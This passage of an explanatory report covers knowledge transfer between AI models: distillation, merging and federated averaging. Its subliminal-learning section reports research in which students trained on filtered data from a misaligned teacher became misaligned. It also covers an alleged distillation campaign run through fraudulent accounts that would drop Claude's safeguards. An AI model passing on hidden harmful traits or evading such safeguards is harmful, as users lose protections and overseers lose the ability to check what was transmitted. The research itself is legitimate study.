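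"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" also reports distilling ten speech-recognition models into one. The ten models' averaged predictions were right for 61.1% of short stretches of sound, compared with 58.9% for a single model. The student, a single model trained on those averaged predictions, reached 60.8%, which is 86% of the gain from averaging. Distillation can therefore give one student most of the benefit of several models. But all ten had learned from the same recordings, so this doesn't show that a student could combine different discoveries from ten models.

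### Training on the teacher's text

A developer often can't train a student to match its teacher's probabilities, because companies that sell access to a model usually provide its text but not its full probabilities, and the two models may divide text into different tokens. It is simpler to have the teacher write answers and fine-tune the student on them. Developers call such text synthetic data, and they can filter it before training, as SpaceXAI did with the solutions that Grok 4.5 wrote for its successor. A developer can also train a model on verified answers that the model wrote itself, without a separate teacher.

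Text carries less information per token than probabilities do, because each token shows only what was chosen, not how likely the alternatives were. The student can still learn the probabilities approximately if it sees enough text.

Another problem is that the student trains on the teacher's text but later has to continue from its own. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* and other papers call this exposure bias. If the teacher seldom misreads error messages, its text contains few examples of recovering from a misreading, so the student, which will misread them more often, doesn't learn how to recover.

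### Correcting the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies probabilities for the next token at each point in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on that text. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one reward for a whole attempt.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared the two methods on a model with eight billion weights that had already been trained on text from a teacher model. The table gives the results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

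| Further training | Correct on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | Processor hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result with about a tenth of the computing time, not counting the time used to train the teacher. The middle column is weaker evidence that distillation taught the student to solve new problems, because the difference is only one of the competition's 30 problems.

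According to *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as a student's attempt goes on. This is a concern for coding agents, whose sessions can last for hours. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes distillation from several specialist teachers, with each question going to the teacher for its subject. A company could use this to combine the skills of separately trained agents in one student.

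### Moving a note into the weights

The teacher and student can also be the same model. In context distillation, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, the teacher copy has a text in its context window and the student copy doesn't. The student learns to respond as if it had the text. Cartridges use a similar method to train a cache, and Composer 2.5 uses one in its training with hints.

For the payment defect, the procedure could go like this:

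1. A developer takes the note "The payment library drops large requests without an error message."
2. A model writes many situations in which the note matters and many in which it doesn't.
3. The student copy responds to each one without the note.
4. The teacher copy, with the note in its context, computes probabilities for each token of the student's response.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
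6. The developer removes the note and tests the student on new situations.

The irrelevant situations serve the same purpose as replay, because the teacher's probabilities there are nearly those of the original model.

A developer has to train the student model without the helpful text in its context. If the text is still there during training, the model gets better at using it and, as *P^2O* (2026) notes, may remain dependent on it.

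*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the loss for the fourth and fifth steps. At each token, it is

Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

averaged over the response, where *q*ᵢ is the student's probability without the note and *p*ᵢ the teacher's with it. This is the reverse KL divergence. The forward version swaps *p* and *q*, and differs from Hinton's loss only by a constant. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains the practical difference. Forward KL penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL penalises it for producing things the teacher considers unlikely, and largely ignores good options that the student never tries.

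That could be a serious weakness for the payment note. Suppose the next word of an explanation could be "size" or "network". The teacher, which has the note, gives each a probability of 0.5, while the student, which doesn't, gives "size" only 0.001. Forward KL then pushes up the student's score for "size" about 70 times as strongly as reverse KL does. A developer could avoid this problem by first training the student on text the teacher wrote with the note, then correcting the student's own attempts. Reverse KL is probably better suited from the start to the skill of handling test failures, because the student already gives an appreciable probability to both reading the message and running the test again.

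*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tested the method with small Qwen models. It reports that students trained on their own attempts consistently did better than students trained on the teacher's text, both on the tasks and on a separate test of following instructions. Some tasks gave the students much more to learn than others. Having the text in context raised accuracy on maths problems from 75.0% to 79.0%, and success at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from 9.4% to 48.4%.

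A fact in a model's weights is harder to correct than one in a note. When the library's makers fix the defect, someone can quickly delete the note, but the developer would have to retrain the model to remove the fact.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on things that nobody meant to include. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue number sequences. They discarded any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. This student never saw the instruction about owls, but it began to name owls as its favourite animal.

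The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained on the outputs of a GPT-4.1 teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

Students also picked up worse traits in this way. They became misaligned, meaning they gave harmful answers, after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on worked reasoning for maths problems had the same effect, even after the researchers had filtered it to keep only correct and harmless content.

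Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether the two models shared an origin. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. This suggests that the numbers contained no ordinary reference to owls, since a different model should have been able to learn from one too.

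They also proved that if a student and a teacher share starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

The two-weight network from the example of forgetting, with output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, illustrates this. The teacher and student both start with weights of 1 and 1, and the teacher then learns a trait that raises its *w*₁ to 1.2. A developer trains the student to match the teacher's output of 2.2 for the input (1, 1). The student's output is 2, so training raises both its weights by 0.1. Its output for (1, 0), which was not in its training data, rises from 1 to 1.1, halfway to the teacher's 1.2.

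A student that starts with weights of 0 and 3 outputs 3 for the input (1, 1). Training it to match the teacher's output of 2.2 lowers both weights by 0.4. The student's output for (1, 0) then falls from 0 to −0.4, which is further from the teacher's output for that input.

Let *d* be the change that the trait made to the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the matrix of how much each output depends on each weight. For small changes and a squared-error loss, the student's first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of that step with *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|², which is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher.

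However, the student won't match the teacher on every question. In the example, its answer to (0, 1) also rises to 1.1, though the teacher's is still 1. Perhaps relatedly, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes acquire a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside language models. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers undid the student's shift, over half of the behaviour disappeared. Different models represent owls with different directions, which would explain why the numbers seldom affect an unrelated model.

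### How far hidden traits can spread

Researchers soon disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized LoRA adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the student's system prompt (its standing instructions) differed between training and testing.

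Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, for adapters of every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each size, the smallest adapters transmitted the preference best. With 25,800 examples, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 examples, training all the weights also transmitted the preference strongly. A small test with full training could therefore miss a trait that a large run on similar data could pass on.

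The claim that teacher and student need a common origin has also weakened. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number sequences from teachers that had varying amounts in common with them. They then compared how likely each student was to name the animal with how likely control students were to name it.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
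| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these effects were statistically significant, so shared starting weights aren't necessary, but they make a large difference. The models had at most about a billion weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language.

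In on-policy distillation, by contrast, a preference for an animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and identical models had no consistent advantage. The student wrote all the text, and a filter removed mentions of the animal, but filtering the text left the animal's name in the teacher's probabilities, which the student was trained on. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each point, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

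Ordinary prose can also carry preferences between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) passed on a liking for certain places, leaders and religions through filtered answers to everyday questions. Such text can contain faint but meaningful associations, so some readers of the post prefer to call the effect "subtle generalization" and reserve "subliminal learning" for signals that only a related model can pick up.

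Hidden transfer is strongest between models with a common origin, which copies of the same model have. If a developer distils the coding agent's skill at handling test failures into a fresh copy of the same model, the copy may also pick up some of the agent's bad habits, including ones that a filter can't find in the data. It is less clear whether a useful skill could pass through unrelated data, since most experiments have tested simple preferences.

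### When students become teachers

When each student becomes the next teacher, losses can build up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. Rare content disappeared first, and later the text became repetitive and strange. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

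This can happen even if each student imitates its teacher perfectly. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions the payment defect, and each generation learns only from a thousand documents that the previous one wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the defect, in which case the next model never learns about it and can't pass it on. Common knowledge is unlikely to be lost this way, but a new discovery is at risk because few documents mention it.

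Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the result depends on discarding the old data. They compared two methods, one in which each generation's output replaces the earlier data and one in which it is added. In a simple statistical model they could solve exactly, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulates, each generation's output is a shrinking share of the total, and the errors add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Experiments with small language models and image generators gave similar results. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

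Developers have little reason to delete their original data, so total collapse is unlikely in practice. But as with replay, keeping that data preserves only the knowledge it contains. If an instance discovered the payment defect after the data was collected, the discovery may exist only in a session log or in text that a later model wrote. To keep the discovery in the lineage, the developer has to save that log or text too.

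### The alleged distillation of Claude

Because a model can be distilled from its text outputs alone, a company can distil a model it doesn't own. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. It alleged that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service.

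| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Alleged targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind a completed response, which would provide step-by-step training text. It also says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

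Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, but its announcement doesn't include the underlying records or a response from the accused companies. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the allegation to argue for export controls on chips. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributed the accusation to Anthropic. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the laboratories' models gained from them.

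Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is accurate, distillation can carry skills between competitors very quickly, though MiniMax would still have had to train and release its own model after collecting the new model's outputs.

Anthropic also warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. That is plausible, because whoever collects the training text can leave out every example of Claude refusing a dangerous request.

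## Merging the weights of separately trained models

A developer who has trained two copies of a model on different material can merge them by doing arithmetic on their weights, without the data that either copy learned from. Distillation, by comparison, requires a training run and usually a lot of text, and merging avoids both.

### Adding up the changes

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the most common way to describe this. A task vector is the change that training made to a model, so for model *i* it is

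*τ*ᵢ = (weights of model *i*) − (base weights).

To merge *n* models, a program adds up their task vectors, multiplies the sum by a number *λ* and adds the result to the base:

merged weights = base weights + *λ*(*τ*₁ + *τ*₂ + … + *τ*ₙ).

Developers choose *λ* by testing different values on held-out data. If *λ* is 1/*n*, the result is the ordinary average of the models' weights.

Suppose a model has just two weights, both equal to 1. Training one copy changes them by (0.6, 0), and training another changes them by (0, −0.4). With *λ* = 1, the merged weights are (1.6, 0.6), which keeps both changes in full. If the second copy's change were (−0.6, 0.4) instead, the merged weights would be (1, 1.4). The two changes to the first weight would cancel, removing all of the first copy's change and the larger part of the second's.

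Averaging avoids large jumps but weakens everything. In the example without a conflict, it gives (1.3, 0.8), so each change survives at half strength.

A real model has billions of weights, which leaves much more room for changes that don't interfere with each other. Ilharco and colleagues trained copies of an image model on eight tasks, such as recognising cars and traffic signs. Most pairs of task vectors were nearly perpendicular, like (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.4). The main exceptions were pairs of similar tasks, such as two that involved reading digits. Merging two copies kept 98.9% of the separate copies' accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2%.

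A developer can also subtract a task vector. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on the model's ability to predict text. A company might be able to remove an agent's bad habit this way, if it could first train a copy in that habit and little else.

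It isn't obvious that adding weights should add skills, because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a partial explanation. When models are fine-tuned from the same base, the merged model's internal activity is approximately the sum of the separate models' activity.

### Why the models need a common base

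Two networks can compute exactly the same function with their internal units in a different order. Suppose a small network is used to decide whether to investigate a failed test. Its input *x*₁ measures the evidence that the failure is real, *x*₂ measures the evidence that it is spurious, and the output should be *x*₁ − *x*₂.

| | First unit reads | Second unit reads | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
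| Network A | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | first − second |
| Network B | *x*₂ | *x*₁ | second − first |
| Average of A and B | half of each | half of each | always 0 |

Both networks give the right answer. But A multiplies its first unit by 1 and B multiplies its first unit by −1, so the averaged weight is 0. The same happens with the second unit, so the merged network loses a skill that both originals had.

Copies trained from the same base mostly avoid this problem because their units start out in the same order. Researchers test whether two models are compatible by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring performance along the way. If performance never drops much, the models have linear mode connectivity. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and reports that networks that share part of their training can often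 pass this test, but accuracy can collapse between networks that share none. Some researchers have had success merging unrelated networks by first reordering their units to match.

A common base isn't always enough. According to *Soup-of-Experts* (2025), models suitable for merging must also have weights that aren't too far apart. This may be why longer training can make merging work less well. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), language models fine-tuned for 2,048 steps scored 81.9% on their own tasks, compared with 78.2% after 256 steps. But merging the longer-trained models gave worse results with every method tested, by at least 2.4%. A company that wants to merge its agents' skills should therefore not simply train each agent to be as good as possible on its own.

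### Model soups

Early work on merging language and image models often combined copies that had learned the same task. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues called the average of such copies a model soup. They trained copies of the same base model with different settings and found that averaging the weights could give better results than choosing a single copy.

A uniform soup averages every copy, while a greedy soup adds copies one at a time and keeps only those that help on held-out data. *LiNeS* (2024) compared the two on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The uniform soup got 79.99% accuracy and the greedy one got 81.01%, so some of the copies were evidently making the average worse.

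Soups don't always help. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, averaged the weights of four copies of Laya, a 421-million-weight model that answers multiple-choice questions. The copies were trained on the same data and differed only in random details of training. The soup scored 0.3 percentage points higher than its members' average, well within the margin of error.

A soup like this mainly averages out incidental differences between training runs, so it isn't evidence that merging can combine what different copies learned from different experience.

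### Trimming and voting: TIES and DARE

When copies have learned different things, their changes are more likely to conflict. TIES, a method from 2023, deals with this in four steps:

1. For each model, set the smallest changes to zero, since they are probably noise.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes across the models. If the total is positive, the weight will go up, and if it is negative, the weight will go down.
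3. Average only the changes that go in the chosen direction.
4. Multiply the result by *λ* and add it to the base.

Suppose three models changed the same weight by 0.6, −0.5 and 0.02. An ordinary average gives 0.04, which is almost nothing. TIES drops the 0.02, chooses the positive direction because 0.6 outweighs 0.5, and uses 0.6. This keeps the first model's whole change and discards the second's. Because TIES chooses one direction for each weight instead of reconciling the changes, it relies on a model whose change is discarded having enough other changes to keep its skill.

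DARE instead removes changes at random:

1. For each model, set each change to zero with probability *p*.
2. Divide the changes that remain by 1 − *p*, so that the expected change stays the same.
3. Combine the results by adding them or by using TIES.

If *p* is 0.9, a change of 0.02 becomes 0.2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Two models' changes to the same weight both survive only 1% of the time, so they rarely conflict. Dropping most of the changes can work only if each skill is spread over many redundant changes, so that a random tenth of them is enough to preserve it.

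Khan and colleagues tested these methods on four versions of Laya, each specialised in one task: coping with misleading option names, sorting requests to a human resources department, ignoring malicious instructions inserted into a text, or ignoring filler in long texts. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement over an ordinary fine-tuned version remained after merging, and how general accuracy changed.

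| Method | Specialists' gains kept | General accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 52% | +1.7 |
| Full sum (*λ* = 1) | 42% | −9.0 |
| TIES | 64% | +1.5 |
| Training one model on all the data (two runs) | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 |

DARE didn't repair the damage done by the full sum. TIES looks better than averaging, but the margins of error overlap, and retraining one specialist with a different random seed changed the averaged model's result by up to 8 points. A model trained on all the data together was clearly best, and beat the specialists at their own specialities.

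Some skills also faded more than others when a specialist's weights were averaged with the ordinary version's. At the halfway point, three of the skills kept 75% to 83% of their gain, but resistance to malicious instructions kept only 33%. Laya is small and never writes text, and language models generated and labelled its data, so these figures may not apply to a large chatbot. Still, the researchers wrote down ten predictions from published theories of merging before the main tests, and seven failed, so developers evidently can't rely on theory to predict which skills a merge will keep.

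### Merging larger models

Larger models seem to merge better. Yadav and colleagues merged versions of Google's 2023 model PaLM 2, at sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. Each version had learned one kind of task, such as summarising or answering questions.

Merging worked much better when the base model had already learned to follow instructions. With eight billion weights, merging two specialists built on such a base kept 91% of their performance, and merging eight kept 86%. With a base that had only been pretrained, merging two kept 66% and merging eight kept 39%. On kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on, a merge of eight large specialists often did better than one model trained on all their data. At the largest size, the choice of merging method made little difference.

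Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, went much further, with 10,866 merged models of up to 72 billion weights. They trained nine specialists at each size, in subjects such as algebra, biology and programming, and merged them in different combinations. Their measure was cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the correct next token. The average result for *k* specialists closely followed the formula

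*L* = *L*∞ + *A*/(*k* + *b*),

where *L*∞ is the limit that the loss approaches as more specialists join, and *A* and *b* are constants for a given model size and merging method. The first few specialists bring most of the benefit. Five achieved 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six achieved 90%. With 32 billion weights, the loss fell from 0.493 for one specialist to 0.430 for nine. A further test on a smaller model extended the pool to 16 specialists and found the same pattern.

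The theory behind the formula suggests that merging many specialists mainly keeps what their changes have in common, so these results don't show that a merged model accumulates nearly everything its members know. Each specialist's change is the average change across all the specialists plus a part unique to that specialist. As more specialists are merged, the unique parts shrink towards zero, and the model approaches the base plus the average change. Wang and colleagues show that this lowers the average loss, but it also shrinks the contribution of any discovery that only one specialist made.

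They also report that merging performs nearly as well as training on all the data together and takes negligible computing time. This is better than the result for Laya, perhaps because their models were larger or because cross-entropy is less sensitive to the loss of a particular skill. On ordinary benchmarks, the gains levelled off after about three specialists.

Average scores can also hide losses on individual questions. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) gives examples from a Llama model with eight billion weights. In these examples, the specialists answered maths questions correctly, followed instructions or refused requests appropriately, but the merged model did not. Giving each specialist an extra round of training to prepare it for merging preserved these behaviours.

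### How Cohere built Command A

Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) gives the clearest account of merging in a released product, a language model of the same name with 111 billion weights. Different teams trained six specialists from a common model that could already follow instructions. The specialists covered code, safety, maths, several languages, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts. Cohere merged them, used reinforcement learning or preference data to train six new specialists from the merged model, and merged those too.

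Both merges were weighted averages. Engineers adjusted each specialist's share by trial and error, and found that more complicated methods did not significantly improve the results. On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the specialists, with the largest drop in code. Brief further training then raised many scores to or above the specialists' level.

Cohere's engineers repeated merges with one specialist model left out to find any that were harming the others. Even small differences in how the specialists formatted their answers could cause this harm, so Cohere included some data from the other fields in every specialist's training. The company concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than how good each one was. Merging took little compute, but Cohere tracked about 500 measures of performance, and testing each merged model took far longer than producing it.

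### What merging could do for the coding agent

Merging can't combine what ordinary deployed instances have learned. They all have the base weights, so every task vector is zero and merging them gives back the base model. This would be true even if a thousand agents had each spent a day learning to judge test failures. Hinton's point that identical copies can average what they learn applies only to copies whose weights have changed.

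Before merging, a company would have to train a separate copy or adapter on each group of sessions. If it trained 100 copies on different customers' sessions, most would probably learn something about test failures, and many of their weight changes would point in similar directions. Averaging the weights would keep the common part of the skill and remove some of the habits specific to one customer's code.

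Merging would poorly preserve knowledge of the payment defect. If only one copy in 100 had learned about it, averaging would shrink a change of 0.6 in one of that copy's weights to 0.006. TIES might preserve more of the change, but only at weights where the other copies' changes didn't outweigh it in the opposite direction. The company could give that copy a larger share in the average, but it would first have to know that the copy had learned something valuable, and by then it could just write a note.

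The company also couldn't merge these changes into a successor trained from a new random start, because the new model's units would be in a different order.

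## Federated learning: averaging the updates of many copies

Developers usually merge models once, after training them separately. They can also repeatedly average the weight changes from many copies of a model during training, and Geoffrey Hinton thinks this gives digital systems a large advantage over people.

### Hinton's claim

In a lecture abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton writes that thousands of identical agents can study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He says this is why chatbots like GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. People can't do this because one brain's connection strengths are of no use in another, so a learner has to imitate a teacher, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". In a talk published as Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate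 Geoffrey Hinton*, he asks the audience to imagine a thousand people who each take a different course and all end up knowing what everyone learned.

Hinton's figures vary from talk to talk. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes. Two summaries of his talks, by Stellar Moments and in TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, give a figure for people of about 100 bits per sentence. At that rate, a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences, or about 1,600 years of speaking one sentence every five seconds without sleeping.

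### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure closest to Hinton's description is federated averaging, which Google researchers published in 2017. It trains one model on data held by many clients, such as phones or hospitals, without collecting the data in one place:

1. A server sends the current weights to the clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data.
3. The clients send back their new weights but keep their data.
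4. The server averages the weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples.
5. The server sends out the average, and the next round begins.

Suppose the model has a single weight. Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples return values of 2, 4 and 5. The new weight is

(100 × 2 + 300 × 4 + 600 × 5) / 1,000 = 4.4.

Averaging the changes gives the same result. If the weight was 3 at the start of the round, the clients changed it by −1, +1 and +2. The weighted average of those changes is +1.4, and adding it to 3 again gives 4.4.

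### When clients' data differ

If each client takes one small training step before the server averages, the result is the same as one step on all the data combined. To communicate less often, clients usually take many steps between averages, and each copy may then move towards weights that suit only its own data.

For example, suppose one weight, *w*, sets how readily the coding agent investigates a failed test. Two customers have the same number of examples. The first customer's error is (*w* − 1)² and the second's is 9(*w* − 2)², perhaps because the second customer loses more when the agent gets this wrong. The total error is lowest, at 0.9, when *w* is 1.9. But if each copy trains until it fits its own customer perfectly, the copies return 1 and 2. Their average is 1.5, which gives a total error of 2.5. Further rounds don't help, because the copies return 1 and 2 every time.

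Developers can average more often, which requires more communication, or penalise copies for moving far from the shared weights, which slows learning. Neither method helps when customers want opposite things. If one customer wants every failed test investigated and another wants most of them rerun, a single shared model won't suit either. It is better to keep their preferences separate, as Hu and colleagues did with notes.

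### What secure aggregation hides

A client's weight changes can reveal something about its data. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of all clients' changes without seeing any single client's. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its changes and the other subtracts from its own, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

In the example with three clients, each one multiplies its weight by its number of examples and then applies its secret numbers:

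| Client | True contribution | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | +5,000 and +8,000 | 13,200 |
| B | 1,200 | −5,000 and +3,000 | −800 |
| C | 3,000 | −8,000 and −3,000 | −8,000 |
| Total | 4,400 | 0 | 4,400 |

The server divides 4,400 by 1,000 examples and gets 4.4, as before. Real systems also need a way to recover the total when a client disconnects partway through.

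The total can still reveal private information, especially with few clients, so developers may combine secure aggregation with differential privacy, which adds noise. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from checking individual contributions, so the server can't identify a client that sends a harmful update or give more influence to one that has learned something valuable.

### DiLoCo: many local steps, one shared update

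Companies that train large language models normally use thousands of closely connected chips. The chips exchange results at every step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. *Agora* (2026) cites the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to this problem. They divided the hardware into groups, called workers, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each copy trains for many steps without contacting the others. The system then averages the changes:

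Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (*θ* − *θ*ₘ),

where *M* is the number of workers, *θ* stands for the weights at the start of the round and *θ*ₘ for worker *m*'s weights at the end.

Subtracting Δ from *θ* would give the ordinary average of the workers' weights. DiLoCo instead makes an "outer" update with momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. The model therefore moves faster in directions that recur across many rounds, and this works much better than plain averaging.

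With eight workers, DiLoCo performed as well as training that synchronised at every step, with 500 times less communication. It also worked well when the workers' data differed. But all the data came from one collection of web text, so this was probably a milder test than customers with conflicting needs would provide.

In the original method, the workers still had to wait for one another. A Google team removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program combines the updates from whichever workers are ready while the others keep training. In tests, models with up to nine billion weights did about as well as conventionally trained ones.

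One of the team's experiments used eight workers that ran at different speeds. The table shows average scores on text and image tests under three rules for when to combine updates.

| When the program combined updates | Text | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When all eight workers were ready | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as any worker was ready | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After a short wait for others to join | 55.3 | 37.0 |

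Passing on each copy's changes immediately was therefore worse than waiting a little to combine several. The experiment used a small model and a short training run, but it suggests that faster sharing isn't always better.

### The largest models trained this way

INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with 10 billion weights, was trained with DiLoCo across computers connected by the internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 72 billion weights and call its training the largest collaborative run of this kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system paid participants for useful contributions.

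| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Local steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Communication time per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |

Covenant-72B's participants reduced communication by sending only part of each update. In every block of 4,096 weights, a participant sent the 64 largest changes, each rounded to one of four values. It added 95% of the unsent remainder to its next update, so that smaller changes could build up until they were large enough to send. The compression made each message more than 146 times smaller. Participants also communicated only once every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times less than if they had sent full updates after every step.

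By this arithmetic, a compressed update is still about 2 GB. Lidin and colleagues give 110 megabits per second as the limit. Uploading the update at that speed would take more than two minutes, so the 70-second figure may assume a faster connection.

Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 from 2023. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, though it was trained on only about half as much text. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that the model "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

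Covenant-72B remains the largest well-documented case of averaging updates from complete copies over the internet, although some companies advertise larger projects. 0G promotes DiLoCoX, a training framework demonstrated with 107 billion weights, but the company itself contrasts this demonstration with Covenant's finished model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces training at the scale of 100 billion weights, but presents its approach as an alternative to having every participant hold the whole model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) describes plans for a model with a trillion weights on the network that Covenant used.

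It also has far fewer participants than the thousands of agents Hinton describes. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but the average round combined updates from only 17.

### Training copies and deployed copies

Hinton's claim is correct for training. In conventional large-scale training, many copies of a model each process part of the data, and the system averages their proposed changes at every step. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton says GPT-4 learned this way, from copies that processed different parts of the internet.

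Using many copies mainly saves time. Averaging the changes from 1,000 copies that each read one document gives the same training step as one copy reading all 1,000 documents. A single machine with enough memory could therefore learn the same things, but far more slowly.

The claim doesn't describe deployed models. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an opinion piece in the South Korean newspaper OhmyNews, criticises Hinton for comparing the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. It points out that today's language models don't learn in real time, and that two copies' experiences might call for changing the same weight in opposite directions.

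The objection about real-time learning is stronger than the one about conflicting changes, which are normal in training and often average out to a good compromise. As with merging, deployed instances have no weight changes to average unless the company first trains copies on their sessions, and that training takes more memory than running the model.

If the company already has the session logs, it can more easily train one model on all of them, as Cursor did with Composer. Federated averaging would mainly be useful when logs have to stay on customers' own computers. Without either kind of training, deployed instances share discoveries mostly through text, which Hinton considers slow when people use it.

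### Bits sent and knowledge gained

In his comparison, Hinton also measures how much the recipient learns by the size of the message. The figures for Covenant-72B show why this is misleading.

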